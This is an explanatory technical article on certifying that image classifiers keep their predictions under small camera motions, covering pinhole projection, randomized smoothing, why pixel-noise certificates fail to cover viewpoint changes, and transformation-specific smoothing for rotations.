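# Certified robustness of image classifiers to camera motion

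## Camera pose, image formation and what a certificate promises

Certified robustness to camera motion is the problem, in machine learning and robotics, of proving that an image classifier will keep giving the same answer when its camera moves a little. An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture a class, such as "orange" or "water bottle", from a fixed list. Robots use classifiers to recognise objects in front of them, but a robot's camera is rarely exactly where its designers assumed. Even if the scene stays the same, a small displacement of the camera can alter a large share of the pixels, which may change the network's answer.

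Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, presented what they believed to be the first guarantee of this kind for image classifiers. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, written with aircraft and road vehicles in mind, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) still describe robustness to camera motion as an open problem, and a pressing one wherever a regulator wants formal evidence before a neural network goes into service.

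### The six axes of camera motion

The pose of a camera is its position and orientation. Each takes three numbers, so a change of pose has six components. The table lists the names that Hu and colleagues (2022) use for these components and the effect of each on the picture. The last column assumes an object 2.8 m away and a focal length of 386 pixels, the values in their experiments.

| Axis | Motion of the camera | Effect on the picture | Size of the effect |
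|---|---|---|---|
| Tx | sideways | near things shift horizontally more than far things | 1 pixel per 7 mm |
| Ty | up or down | near things shift vertically more than far things | 1 pixel per 7 mm |
| Tz | forwards or backwards, along the line of sight | things grow or shrink about the centre | about 4% larger after 0.1 m forwards |
| Rx | pitch (nodding) | everything shifts vertically, near and far alike | 1 pixel per 0.15° |
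| Ry | yaw (turning left or right) | everything shifts horizontally, near and far alike | 1 pixel per 0.15° |
| Rz | roll (tilting about the line of sight) | the picture turns about its centre | 1 pixel per 0.7° at the left and right edges, nothing at the centre |

Axis labels vary between papers. Durand and colleagues define their angles with the x axis pointing forwards, so their x axis is the z axis in the table. The names pitch, yaw and roll are safer when comparing papers.

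A camera motion perturbation is a bounded change in the camera's pose while the scene stays fixed, such as a sideways shift of up to 5 cm or a yaw of up to 2.5 degrees.

### From a scene to pixels

The standard description of a camera is the pinhole model, in which all light passes through one point, the camera centre, on its way to a flat image. Put the origin at the camera centre, with X pointing right, Y down and Z straight ahead. Z is then the depth of a point, and a point at (X, Y, Z) appears at the pixel coordinates

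u = f · X/Z + c_x  and  v = f · Y/Z + c_y.

Here f is the focal length in pixels, and (c_x, c_y) is the principal point, the pixel straight ahead of the camera, usually near the middle of the image. Dividing by Z makes distant things look small.

When the camera shifts by a vector t and turns by a rotation R, a point that had coordinates P relative to the camera acquires the coordinates R⁻¹(P − t). Dividing by the new depth gives the new pixel. Three of the six axes are enough to show the pattern for the horizontal coordinate:

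- sideways shift t_x: u = f · (X − t_x)/Z + c_x
- forward shift t_z: u = f · X/(Z − t_z) + c_x
- yaw by an angle θ: u = f · (X cos θ − Z sin θ)/(X sin θ + Z cos θ) + c_x

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the yaw formula by Z leaves only the ratio X/Z, which the original pixel already determines, so the result does not depend on depth. Durand and colleagues write the formula purely in terms of pixel positions and point out that it holds for a scene of any shape, since the camera centre has not moved. The formulas for translations still depend on depth, so a single photograph does not contain enough information to compute what a shifted camera would see.

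Hu and colleagues (2022) therefore start from a point cloud, a dense set of coloured 3D points. To produce the image at a given pose, their program projects all the points and rounds each position down to a whole pixel. Several points often land in the same pixel, such as one on a jam jar and one on the wall behind it. The program keeps the colour of the point with the smallest depth and discards the others. This rule, known as z-buffering, handles occlusion, so the jar hides the patch of wall behind it until the camera has moved far enough to see past the jar.

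With z-buffering, as the camera slides along one axis, a pixel keeps exactly the same colour while the same point remains nearest, and jumps to another colour when a different point takes over. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* that the pixel value is therefore a piecewise constant function of the pose, which matters for proofs. They also concede that images made this way may differ from those of a real camera. A real sensor collects light over the whole area of a pixel, and real lenses distort and blur the picture. Durand and colleagues assume that the lens distortion is known, so that they can remove it before the geometric calculations. A coloured point cloud also gives each point the same colour from every direction, which excludes reflections, so the simulated room of Hu and colleagues (2022) has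 rough, unreflective surfaces.

### How far a pixel moves

The formulas convert millimetres and degrees into pixels. Hu and colleagues (2022) use test images from their simulated MetaRoom dataset. Each image measures 160 by 90 pixels, the focal length is 386 pixels, and the camera stands 2.8 m from the centre of a room where an object sits on a small table.

A sideways camera shift t_x moves the object by 386 × t_x/2.8 pixels, so one pixel corresponds to 2.8/386 m, or about 7 mm. A shift of 5 cm moves the object by 7 pixels, which is a lot in a picture where an object 10 cm wide covers only 14 pixels. The far wall is about 3 m behind the table and moves a little under half as far, so the object also shifts relative to its background.

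A yaw of θ moves a point at the centre of the picture by f · tan θ. A turn of one degree shifts the object by nearly 7 pixels, so one pixel corresponds to about 0.15 degrees. For the object alone, one degree of yaw looks much like 5 cm of sideways motion. The two motions differ in their effect on the wall, which shifts by the same amount as the object only under yaw.

Moving 0.1 m towards the object reduces its depth from 2.8 m to 2.7 m and enlarges it by a factor of 2.8/2.7, or about 4%. The object, originally 14 pixels wide, gains half a pixel. Moving 0.1 m sideways would instead shift it by its own width. The same radius in metres therefore allows very different changes to the image on different axes, and a guarantee over 0.1 m of forward motion covers a much smaller change than one over 0.1 m sideways.

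### What a certificate covers

A robustness certificate is a proof, for one input, that a classifier's prediction stays the same for every perturbation in a stated set. For camera motion, the input is the image x from the original pose. If φ(x, α) is the image after a pose change α and g is the classifier, the certificate proves that g(φ(x, α)) = g(x) for every α in the set. The certified radius is the perturbation size up to which this is proven, measured in metres or degrees for camera motion. For pixel noise, a bounded change added directly to the pixel values, the radius is usually a Euclidean (L2) length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all pixels.

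A certificate covers every camera position in a stated range. Testing cannot do this, because there are infinitely many positions within 5 cm of a given one and a tester can try only some of them. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a network fail, has the same problem. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in their survey, *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, that defences supported only by tests can usually be attacked again by someone who adapts to them. Verification instead bounds the accuracy under any attack that meets the stated conditions.

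A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that receives a different class, but it does not establish that the prediction is right, because a wrong prediction can be just as stable as a correct one. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imagined classifier that returns the same class for every image with a fixed probability of 0.75. The classifier is useless, yet every input receives a certificate. An input that an attacker has already altered can also receive one. A certificate that a robot computes in the field, where nobody knows the true label, therefore shows only that the prediction is steady under small movements.

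Certificates can be deterministic or probabilistic. Deterministic methods bound the network's output mathematically, so their guarantees hold with certainty. Probabilistic methods give a guarantee that is false with some small probability, which the user chooses in advance. Durand and colleagues consider the probabilistic guarantee weaker, and logically it is. But deterministic methods scale poorly to large networks, and according to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), this is why randomized smoothing became the most widely used probabilistic method.

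### Randomized smoothing for pixel noise

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier g from a trained network f, called the base classifier. To classify an image x, g runs f on many copies of x, each with fresh Gaussian noise added to every pixel, and returns the class that f gives most often. Formally, g(x) is the class c that maximizes the probability that f(x + ε) = c, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each pixel.

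Lecuyer and colleagues had proposed the technique as a provable defence, and Li and colleagues had improved their bound, before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact radius. Suppose that under the noise f returns its favourite class A with probability at least pA, and every other class with probability at most pB. Then g returns A for every image within the L2 distance

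R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of x. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution: it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. With only two classes pB is 1 − pA, and the radius simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). At σ = 0.5, a vote share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 99% gives 1.16.

The reason it works is easiest to see with two classes. The noisy copies of x form a round cloud centred on x. If an attacker adds a change δ to the image, the whole cloud moves by δ and keeps its shape, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily when δ is small compared with σ. The base classifier f assigns at least a share pA of the old cloud to class A. Nothing is known about how f divides up the space of images, so to find the smallest share of the new cloud that A could have, we have to assume the worst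 case. In that case, class A lies where the old cloud is dense relative to the new one, on the side facing away from δ. The ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of δ, so the boundary of this worst-case classifier is a flat plane at right angles to δ. To leave a share pA of the old cloud on A's side, the plane must be σ · Φ⁻¹(pA) away from x.

As the cloud moves towards the plane, A's share shrinks, falling to one half when the cloud's centre reaches the plane, after a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). Until then A has the majority, and with any other base classifier that starts from the same vote share, A keeps at least as large a share. In the example with σ = 0.5 and a 90% share, a change of length 0.3 can reduce A's share to 75% at worst. With more than two classes, the runner-up gains while A loses, and R is the shortest distance at which their shares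 could be equal.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is tight, meaning that pA and pB alone cannot certify a larger one. The classifier with the flat boundary is consistent with those two values and changes its answer just outside R. A real network may well keep the same answer beyond R, but proving that would require knowledge of its internals. The theorem requires no such knowledge, so it applies to networks of any size or design. The proof also does not rely on the coordinates being pixel values, which later allowed other researchers to add the noise to the parameters of a transformation.

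The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it, and is of little use unless that network classifies noisy images well. Networks trained only on clean images usually don't, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they certified correct answers for 49% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255. Certifying larger radii required more noise, which reduced accuracy on unperturbed images. The classifier best suited to radius 0.5 labelled 67% of these images correctly, while the one for radius 3.0 labelled 44% correctly.

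Later work has raised these figures with the same formula. The best certified accuracy at small radii now comes from cleaning each noisy image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. Doing well at both small and large radii has been harder, because no single σ suits both. Sun and colleagues used a second smoothed model to choose σ for each image, and proved that the certificate holds as long as the choice stays constant throughout the certified region. On ImageNet this gained 17.1% over earlier methods at radius 1.0; on the smaller CIFAR-10 images it required about 60% more computation per prediction. The same radius also applies to outputs other than class labels. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, use it to certify maps that mark which pixels mattered for a prediction.

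### Estimating the vote by sampling

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, since that would mean adding up its outputs over all possible noise. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling, drawing noise at random and counting the network's outputs. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies (they used 100) and note the most frequent class. This is the guess for A.
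2. Draw a much larger fresh set (they used 100,000) and count how often the base classifier returns A.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound for pA, a value that the true probability exceeds with confidence 1 − α. They set α to 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, take pB to be one minus the bound and report the class with the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses fresh samples to avoid bias, because a class chosen for its high count in one sample will tend to look more probable in that sample than it really is. The confidence bound guards against overestimating the probability by chance. Suppose 950 out of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as A. The raw share of 0.95 would give a radius of about 1.6σ, but the 99% lower bound is about 0.93, so the radius to report is about 1.5σ.

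Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all n sampled copies get the same label, other copies might not, so the lower bound on that label's probability is α^(1/n) instead of 1. With α = 0.001, a thousand samples allow a radius of at most about 2.5σ, and a hundred thousand allow about 3.8σ. This is why plots of certified accuracy against radius tend to fall gently and then drop to zero at one point. The drop is due mainly to the number of samples, not the network. Hu and colleagues (2022), who sample camera motions instead of pixel noise, use 1,000 samples at 99% confidence, which limits their radius to about 2.6σ.

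Certification is slow because it requires repeated passes through the network. Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a radius took only 100 samples and 0.15 seconds, but at that sample size the classifier abstained on 12% of images.

### Three measures of accuracy

Studies of camera motion report three numbers, each a share of the same test set.

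- Benign accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the classifier labels correctly.
- Empirical robust accuracy is the share that stay correct under every perturbation the experimenters actually tried.
- Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share that the classifier labels correctly and for which a certificate holds at that radius. The demand for a correct label answers the objection of Cullen and colleagues as far as test sets go, where the true class is known.

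For the empirical measure, Hu and colleagues (2022) spaced 5 or 100 camera poses evenly over the permitted range and counted an image as a failure if the classifier got any pose wrong. They used a grid instead of the gradient-based attacks common for pixel noise because earlier studies had found that such attacks do no better than a grid for spatial changes.

The true robust accuracy, the share of images that stay correct at every pose in the range, lies between the last two measures. A search can only overestimate it, because the failures it finds are real but an image may pass all 100 poses and fail at one in between. A finer search can only lower the score. Certification can only underestimate robust accuracy, because every certified image stays correct throughout the range, but the method assumes the worst case for everything it has not measured and may therefore leave out other images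 that also stay correct.

One of their classifiers, a smoothed ResNet-50 (a common network design) whose training included images from randomly moved camera poses, shows how narrow the gap can be. The camera moves up to 0.1 m forwards or backwards. The classifier labelled 104 of 120 test images correctly without any motion (86.7%). Of these, 102 stayed correct when tested at 5 poses and 99 when tested at 100 poses (82.5%). Certificates covered 98 (81.7%). So the number of images that stay correct over the whole range is 98 or 99, unless a certificate is false. Each certificate has an error probability of up to 1%, so one of the 98 might be false.

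Both bounds must apply to the same classifier. Without smoothing, the same trained network classified only 93 images (77.5%) correctly under all 100 poses, fewer than the 98 that had certificates. This can happen because the certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier. They would not cover a robot that ran the network without smoothing to save time.

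## Why protection against pixel noise does not cover a moved camera

Certificates against pixel noise are older and better developed than certificates against camera motion. Since a moved camera affects the network only through the pixel values, a pixel certificate with a large enough radius would cover camera motion as well. Three premises explain why this does not work:

1. A camera motion of a few millimetres can change an image by an L2 distance of 5 to 10.
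2. Current pixel certificates reach distances of about 1 or 2, and only for some images.
3. A ball of images large enough to contain the moved views also contains pictures of other objects, so no useful classifier gives the same answer throughout it.

Better methods may enlarge the certified radii, but they cannot remove the other objects from the ball.

### How far a small motion takes the image

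Each pixel of a 160 by 90 MetaRoom image has three colour values. Let each value run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and suppose that a vertical edge, such as a door frame, crosses the picture from top to bottom, with the values on its two sides differing by 0.5. If the edge moves one pixel sideways, a column of 90 pixels takes on the colour from the other side. That changes 90 × 3 = 270 values by 0.5 each, so the L2 distance between the old picture and the new one is

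√(270 × 0.5²) ≈ 8.2.

Shifting the camera sideways by 7 mm or yawing it by 0.15 degrees is enough to move an edge at the object's distance by one pixel column. A 5 cm shift changes seven columns. The Euclidean distance between the original and shifted images grows with the square root of the number of changed values, so for the 5 cm shift it is about 22.

The distances are smaller when only a small object shifts in the image. If a square object is 14 pixels wide and 0.5 brighter than the plain wall behind it, shifting it by one pixel changes a column of 14 pixels on each side, which gives a distance of 4.6. Shifting it by seven pixels gives a distance of 12.1.

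A real sensor makes the jump gradual because each pixel averages the light that falls on it, so a shift of a tenth of a pixel changes the column by only a tenth of the contrast. But the full-height edge stays within an L2 distance of 1 only if it moves by less than 0.12 pixels. The camera can therefore move less than 1 mm sideways, or yaw by about 0.02 degrees.

### How far pixel certificates reach

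The table compares these distances with recent certificates on two standard image datasets. The second column repeats the edge calculation for each dataset's image size, assuming the usual 224 by 224 pixels for ImageNet.

| Images | L2 change when the edge moves one pixel | Certificate | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 13.0 | randomized smoothing | 52.4% at radius 1.0, 25.2% at 2.0 |
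| ImageNet | 13.0 | deterministic | 41.2% at radius 0.14, 22.4% at 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels) | 4.9 | randomized smoothing | 6.7% at radius 2.0, 3.1% at 2.5 |

The smoothing figures are the best at each radius in the comparison by Sun and colleagues, and no single classifier achieves them all. The one that reaches 52.4% at radius 1.0 on ImageNet certifies nothing at 2.0. The deterministic figures come from *LipNeXt*, in which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) designed a network whose output cannot change faster than its input. The radius can therefore be computed directly from the winning class's lead over the others, without sampling. They scaled the design up to 2 billion parameters, far more than earlier networks of this type, and trained a separate version for each radius. The version for radius 1.0 labelled 41.0% of unperturbed images correctly.

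Pixel certificates might reach further on MetaRoom than on ImageNet, because MetaRoom's 20 kinds of object are easier to tell apart than ImageNet's thousand classes. But certifying a radius of 8.2 by smoothing would still take noise with a standard deviation σ of about 2.2, more than twice the range from black to white, since the radius is at most 3.8σ when all 100,000 samples agree. A network could still detect a large bright patch under such noise by averaging over many pixels, but it would lose most of the detail.

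### Why a larger radius would not help

Suppose the square object is an orange, and someone paints over it in the picture until only wall is left. This changes all 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 of its values by 0.5, a distance of 12.1. Moving the camera 5 cm to the side shifts the orange by seven pixels, which uncovers seven columns of wall and covers seven others, so the distance is the same. Any ball around the original picture that contains the shifted view therefore also contains a picture with no orange. A classifier that gives one answer throughout the ball must label both pictures "orange".

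The distance between pictures with different correct labels also limits the radius that any method can certify. If another object with the same outline replaces the orange, and its colour values differ from the orange's by 0.5, the two pictures are again 12.1 apart. If a classifier labels both correctly, their certified balls cannot overlap, because a picture inside both would need two labels. The two radii therefore add up to at most 12.1, or 6.1 each if they are equal. In this example, even a perfect pixel certificate with that radius could cover a one-pixel shift of the orange (7 mm of sideways motion), which changes the picture by 4.6, but not a two-pixel shift (15 mm), which changes it by 6.5.

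Many certificates limit the largest change to any single value instead of the L2 length, but this does not solve the problem. Moving the edge is a change of size 0.5 by this measure, however long the edge is. Since all values lie between 0 and 1, every possible picture is within 0.5 of a uniform mid-grey one. A classifier with a certificate of that size for every picture would have to give every picture the same class as the grey one.

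A ball lets every value in an image change independently, whereas camera motion changes them together. A MetaRoom image has 43,200 values, so it is a point in a space of 43,200 dimensions. The images a camera takes while sliding along one axis form a single path through that space, and a motion certificate needs to cover only that path. Durand and colleagues likewise note that, for deterministic verification, a ball large enough to hold the moved views gives bounds on the network's output that are too loose to prove anything.

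### Evidence that viewpoint changes cause failures

If a pixel certificate does not cover a camera movement, the network may still classify the resulting image correctly. It may well give the same label after a shift that changes thousands of pixel values, as people do, but experiments are needed to show whether networks actually do this.

The first experiments to search for bad viewpoints treated the viewpoint as something an attacker could choose. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) traces this history. Alcorn and colleagues searched for poses that classifiers got wrong and found the classifiers highly susceptible. They used a differentiable renderer, a program that can calculate how each change to a 3D object's pose alters its picture. ViewFool (2022) removed the need for a hand-made 3D model by building one from photographs of the object with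 a neural radiance field, a network that learns to render a scene from new angles. It then searches for a distribution of viewpoints that fool the classifier, using an objective that favors broader distributions. It therefore finds a region of bad viewpoints instead of one exact pose that a real camera would probably miss.

These attacks range widely around an object, whereas Hu and colleagues (2022) tested much smaller motions with a camera on the hand of a real robot arm. Their ResNet-50 correctly labelled 83.3% of images of six objects taken from 114 camera poses. They then tried ten poses within 1.25 cm or 2.5 degrees of each original pose, along one axis at a time. The share of images that stayed correct at all ten poses fell to between 74.6% for yaw and 82.5% for roll.

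Larger drops appear in robot policies, the programs that turn camera images into movements. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, which are networks trained on images and text, then trained further to control a robot from written instructions. In *VersaCamVLA*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested one of the best known, π0.5 (pi-0.5) from Physical Intelligence. They trained it with four cameras in fixed places, then moved the cameras around the workspace, changing their direction, distance and pitch. On a set of simulated two-armed tasks, its average success rate fell from 48.88% to 32.88%. On a real two-armed robot that had to pick up a cube, stack three cubes and insert a test tube, success fell from 41.67% to 13.33%. With 20 attempts at each task, this was a fall from 25 successes out of 60 to 8, which is too large to explain by chance.

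The policy results show that camera pose affects robots in current use, but a classifier on the same robot would not necessarily lose 16 points, because its task is easier. The correct label for an orange is the same from every side and anywhere in the picture, so a classifier does not need to locate it. A policy has to use the picture to locate the orange and reach it, and moving the camera breaks the learned link between positions in the picture and positions in the room.

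### Average-case testing as an alternative

Attackers look for the pixel changes that do the most harm, but a camera can move by accident, as when its bracket bends. If the motion is accidental, it may be enough to know how often the classifier fails at a typical pose. Testing can establish this with little effort for any network, without a theorem. An engineer who tries 1,000 random poses for an image and sees no failures can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the classifier fails at fewer than 0.3% of such poses.

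The worst-case figures can also overstate the danger. In simulation, one of the ResNet-50 classifiers of Hu and colleagues (2022) labelled 88.3% of 120 images correctly at the original pose, but only 63.3% correctly at all of 100 poses within 5 cm to either side. If each of the 30 images lost had failed at just one of the 100 poses, average accuracy over all poses would have fallen by only a quarter of a percentage point.

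Three features of camera motion weaken this case for averages. The first is that pose errors last. A camera knocked 3 cm to the side stays there until someone notices. If a robot looks at the same shelf from the same place every day, and the new pose happens to be one from which it misreads the water bottle, it will make that mistake every day, even if the failure rate averaged over all poses is low.

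A camera on a robot's swaying arm passes through every position between the two ends of its swing and takes pictures along the way. Over enough swings, it will take some pictures close to the worst pose for the classifier, even without an attacker steering it there. One bad frame matters less if the robot averages its answers over many frames than if it acts on each frame at once.

Finally, the 0.3% holds only for the distribution from which the engineer drew the poses. Choosing that distribution well requires knowing how often brackets slip and by how much, which may differ between a laboratory and a factory floor. A certificate requires only the range of poses, not how often each one occurs.

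Average-case testing therefore seems enough when a mistake only means trying again and engineers have measured how the camera moves in use. The worst case within the range is more relevant when a single mistake can injure someone or a pose error can persist unnoticed. How common the bad poses are still matters, and the spread of the viewpoint distributions that ViewFool searches for is one indication that some failures cover whole regions of viewpoints.

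### Training as an alternative

One could also reply that engineers should train the network to cope with moved cameras and skip the proof. There is good evidence that such training works. In experiments by Han and colleagues, a version of π0.5 with an added module that combines the cameras' images with their known positions lost only 0.8 points at new camera poses in simulation, while the original lost 16. On the real robot, it had three more successes in 60 at the new poses than at the old ones, which may be chance.

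A policy can also be adapted after the camera moves, with little new data and few changes to the model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, kept almost all of the robot policy π0.5 fixed and adjusted only how it processes images, using one human demonstration per task from the new viewpoint. Rescaling and shifting the image features, with about 4,000 adjustable parameters, raised the success rate at new viewpoints from 48.5% to 87.1% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. Adjusting 4.7 million parameters inside the image encoder raised it to 90.8%. They conclude that the policy can still choose the right actions and that the failures come mainly from how it represents the scene. But the method needs a demonstration from the new viewpoint, so somebody must first notice that the camera has moved, which makes it better suited to planned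 camera changes than to accidental ones.

Training in advance avoids that problem but leaves gaps. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (Jeong, Chun and Kim, 2026) presents VILA, a method that trains a network to represent the same physical movement in the same way from every camera. The experiment used 25 camera positions, spread over 180 degrees around the scene and 30 degrees of elevation. Jeong, Chun and Kim trained on 10 positions and tested on all 25, with 20 attempts at each. The table compares VILA with a standard image network trained on the same 10 positions.

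| Simulated task | Standard network, training views | Standard network, new views | VILA, training views | VILA, new views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 97.0% | 77.0% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Precise pick and place | 57.0% | 8.7% | 69.0% | 19.8% |
| Stack three blocks | 64.0% | 23.7% | 69.0% | 53.7% |
| Load a coffee machine | 63.0% | 0.4% | 63.0% | 12.7% |
| Put a mug in a cabinet | 55.5% | 9.7% | 56.8% | 27.9% |

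VILA does better at the new views on every task, but it still loses about 50 points on two tasks. The views are far apart, so part of the loss comes from training the network on so few of them. A test on a real robot changed the view much less, by up to 5 degrees and 5 cm. At three new views, VILA picked and placed a block in 19 of 30 attempts, and the standard network did so in 1 of 30.

The simulated ResNet-50 that fell from 88.3% to 63.3% is closer to the cases that certificates address, because it is a classifier and the motions were within 5 cm. It fell even though its training had included motion augmentation, which adds images from randomly moved camera poses along the same axis. Augmentation shows the network a finite number of poses and does not guarantee that it is right at the poses in between. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition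 via Adversarial Training*, went further by repeatedly searching for diverse viewpoints that fooled a classifier and training it on them. This made various classifiers significantly more robust, but the paper also develops a certificate for viewpoints to support the experimental results with a guarantee.

Training can make a classifier steady, while a certificate establishes how steady it is for a given image. The test results give a reason to doubt that training alone is always enough. Depending on the method and the task, success at new poses ranged from nearly the same as at the training poses to nearly zero, and success at the training poses was not enough to predict the outcome. In the table, both methods succeed in 63.0% of attempts at the coffee machine from the training views.

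### Why a robot may need both guarantees

Hu and colleagues (2022) distinguish the network's own weakness to small changes in its input from uncertainty about how the sensor captures the scene. A loose screw or a soft tyre can change the camera's pose, but the pixels still accurately record what the camera sees. Someone who breaks into the link between camera and computer can change the pixel values without touching the camera. These problems need separate fixes, such as tightening the screw and encrypting the link.

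Neither guarantee implies the other. Most views from a moved camera lie far outside the ball that a pixel certificate covers. A motion certificate, however wide its range, does not apply to a picture with a faint pattern of tampering, because a camera would not see that picture from any pose. Training against one problem does not reliably carry over to the other either. Durand and colleagues found that networks trained to resist pixel attacks were often hard to verify under small changes of pitch or yaw.

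Separate certificates for pixel noise and camera motion do not cover the two combined. Suppose an image has a pixel certificate with radius 1 and a motion certificate for 5 cm to either side. The camera then slips 3 cm sideways, and an intruder adds a change of length 0.5 to the new image. The pixel certificate does not cover the result, which is much further than 1 from the original image, and the motion certificate does not cover the intruder's change. Covering this case requires a joint guarantee against motion and noise.

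## Smoothing over the parameters of an image transformation

When a camera slides along or turns about one axis, a single number specifies each image along its path. Randomized smoothing can add noise to that number instead of to the pixels. To protect a classifier against rotated images, for example, a program rotates the image by many random angles, runs the base classifier on each rotated copy and returns the most frequent class. Researchers first developed this method for transformations of two-dimensional images, such as rotations, shifts and changes of brightness.

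Let φ(x, α) be the image x after a transformation with parameter α, where α = 0 changes nothing. The smoothed classifier g(x) returns the class that f gives most often to φ(x, ε), where ε is now a random angle or shift with standard deviation σ. The goal is to certify a radius in the parameter's own unit, such as 10 degrees.

### Two transformations in a row

A certificate compares the vote at x with the vote at a transformed image φ(x, α). The second vote involves two transformations, first the perturbation α and then the random ε. The theorem for pixel noise can be used only if these two compose into a single transformation.

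Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *TSS* (short for transformation-specific smoothing), call a transformation resolvable if

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ_α(β))

for every picture x and all α and β. Here γ_α is a smooth function of the parameter alone that never gives the same value for two different β. In words, applying the transformation twice equals applying it once with some other parameter value. If that value is simply α + β, the transformation is additive. Brightness is the plainest case, since adding 0.1 to every pixel and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. Gaussian blur is additive too, provided that the parameter is the square of the blur's width.

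Additivity turns f(φ(φ(x, α), ε)) into f(φ(x, α + ε)). For a fixed x, F(β) = f(φ(x, β)) is a classifier whose only input is the number β. The smoothed classifier g takes a vote of F over the same Gaussian noise, centred on 0 for the original picture and on α for the transformed one. Cohen and colleagues' theorem therefore applies, with noise on the number line instead of in the space of images. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the radius formula carries over unchanged, with the radius and σ now in units of the parameter. If an additive transformation has an angle as its parameter, σ is 30 degrees and 90% of the votes go to one class, the certified radius is 38 degrees. With several parameters, each can have its own σ, and the certified set becomes an ellipsoid.

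When smoothing is applied to a transformation's parameters, the size of the change in pixel values doesn't matter. Adding 0.4 to each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image moves it by an L2 distance of 155, about a hundred times the radius that pixel certificates cover. But the smoothed classifier only needs to be robust to a change of 0.4 in one parameter, the amount added.

Some transformations are resolvable but not additive. Suppose a program adds b to every pixel and then multiplies by e^k to change the contrast. Doing this with (k₁, b₁) and then with (k₂, b₂) is equivalent to doing it once with k₁ + k₂ and b₁ + e^(−k₁) · b₂. The effect of the second brightness change therefore depends on the first contrast change, and the noise distribution changes shape as well as position. Li and colleagues prove a more general theorem for such cases, which compares the distribution of parameters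 before and after the perturbation and finds the worst classifier consistent with the votes. The theorem also allows other kinds of noise. For blur, whose parameter is never negative, exponential noise gives larger radii than Gaussian noise.

If a transformation is additive and its parameter can be negative, then applying −α undoes α, so the transformation cannot discard any information. A brightness change meets this condition only if it clips no pixels at black or white, and Li and colleagues leave clipping out of their brightness transformation. They treat a shift by whole pixels as additive if the program fills the gap at the edge with a reflection of the image, but not if it fills the gap with black. Strictly, reversing the shift must also restore the pixels pushed out at the opposite edge, so those pixels must wrap around to the other side.

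### Why rotating a picture is harder

Rotating a digital image by 15 degrees twice gives only roughly the same result as rotating it by 30 degrees once, because its pixels sit on a fixed grid. To rotate an image, a program calculates where each pixel of the new image came from in the old one. That point usually falls between four old pixels, so the program averages them, giving the nearer ones more weight. This is called bilinear interpolation, and recent work on deterministic verification, such as *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), still uses it to define rotation.

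Because of interpolation, two half-pixel shifts do not give the same image as one whole-pixel shift. In a row of black pixels (value 0) with one white pixel (value 1), the first half-pixel shift leaves two grey pixels of 0.5 each, and the second leaves three of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A single whole-pixel shift keeps one white pixel, so the two results are 0.61 apart in L2 distance. Rounding each value to one of 256 levels adds a smaller error.

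The smoothed classifier therefore votes on copies that have been interpolated twice when the input is a rotated image, but only once when it is the original. A network might label the two sets differently, so the theorem no longer applies. Rotation also pushes the corners out of the frame, so both groups darken everything outside a central circle before classification.

### Absorbing the interpolation error

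Fischer and colleagues keep the random angles and make the classifier inside the vote insensitive to interpolation error, which they define as the difference between rotating a picture by γ and then β, and rotating it once by β + γ. Let E be an upper bound on the L2 length of this error. If the inner classifier gives the same label to any two pictures within E of each other that arise in this process, it labels the twice-rotated and once-rotated pictures the same, and the radius formula applies again.

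Ordinary smoothing with pixel noise provides such an inner classifier. The procedure therefore takes an outer vote over angles and, for each angle, an inner vote over noisy copies. A bound that holds for all but a small share ρ of the random angles is enough, if one subtracts ρ from pA and adds it to pB. The design works because the pixel certificate has to cover only the interpolation error, not the rotation itself. The bounds E were about 0.5 on small images and around 1 on ImageNet, small enough for pixel certificates to cover, and blurring the images first helped keep them low. The procedure requires heavy computation. On ImageNet, 50 angles with 2,500 noisy copies each require 125,000 passes through the network, or about 100 seconds per image.

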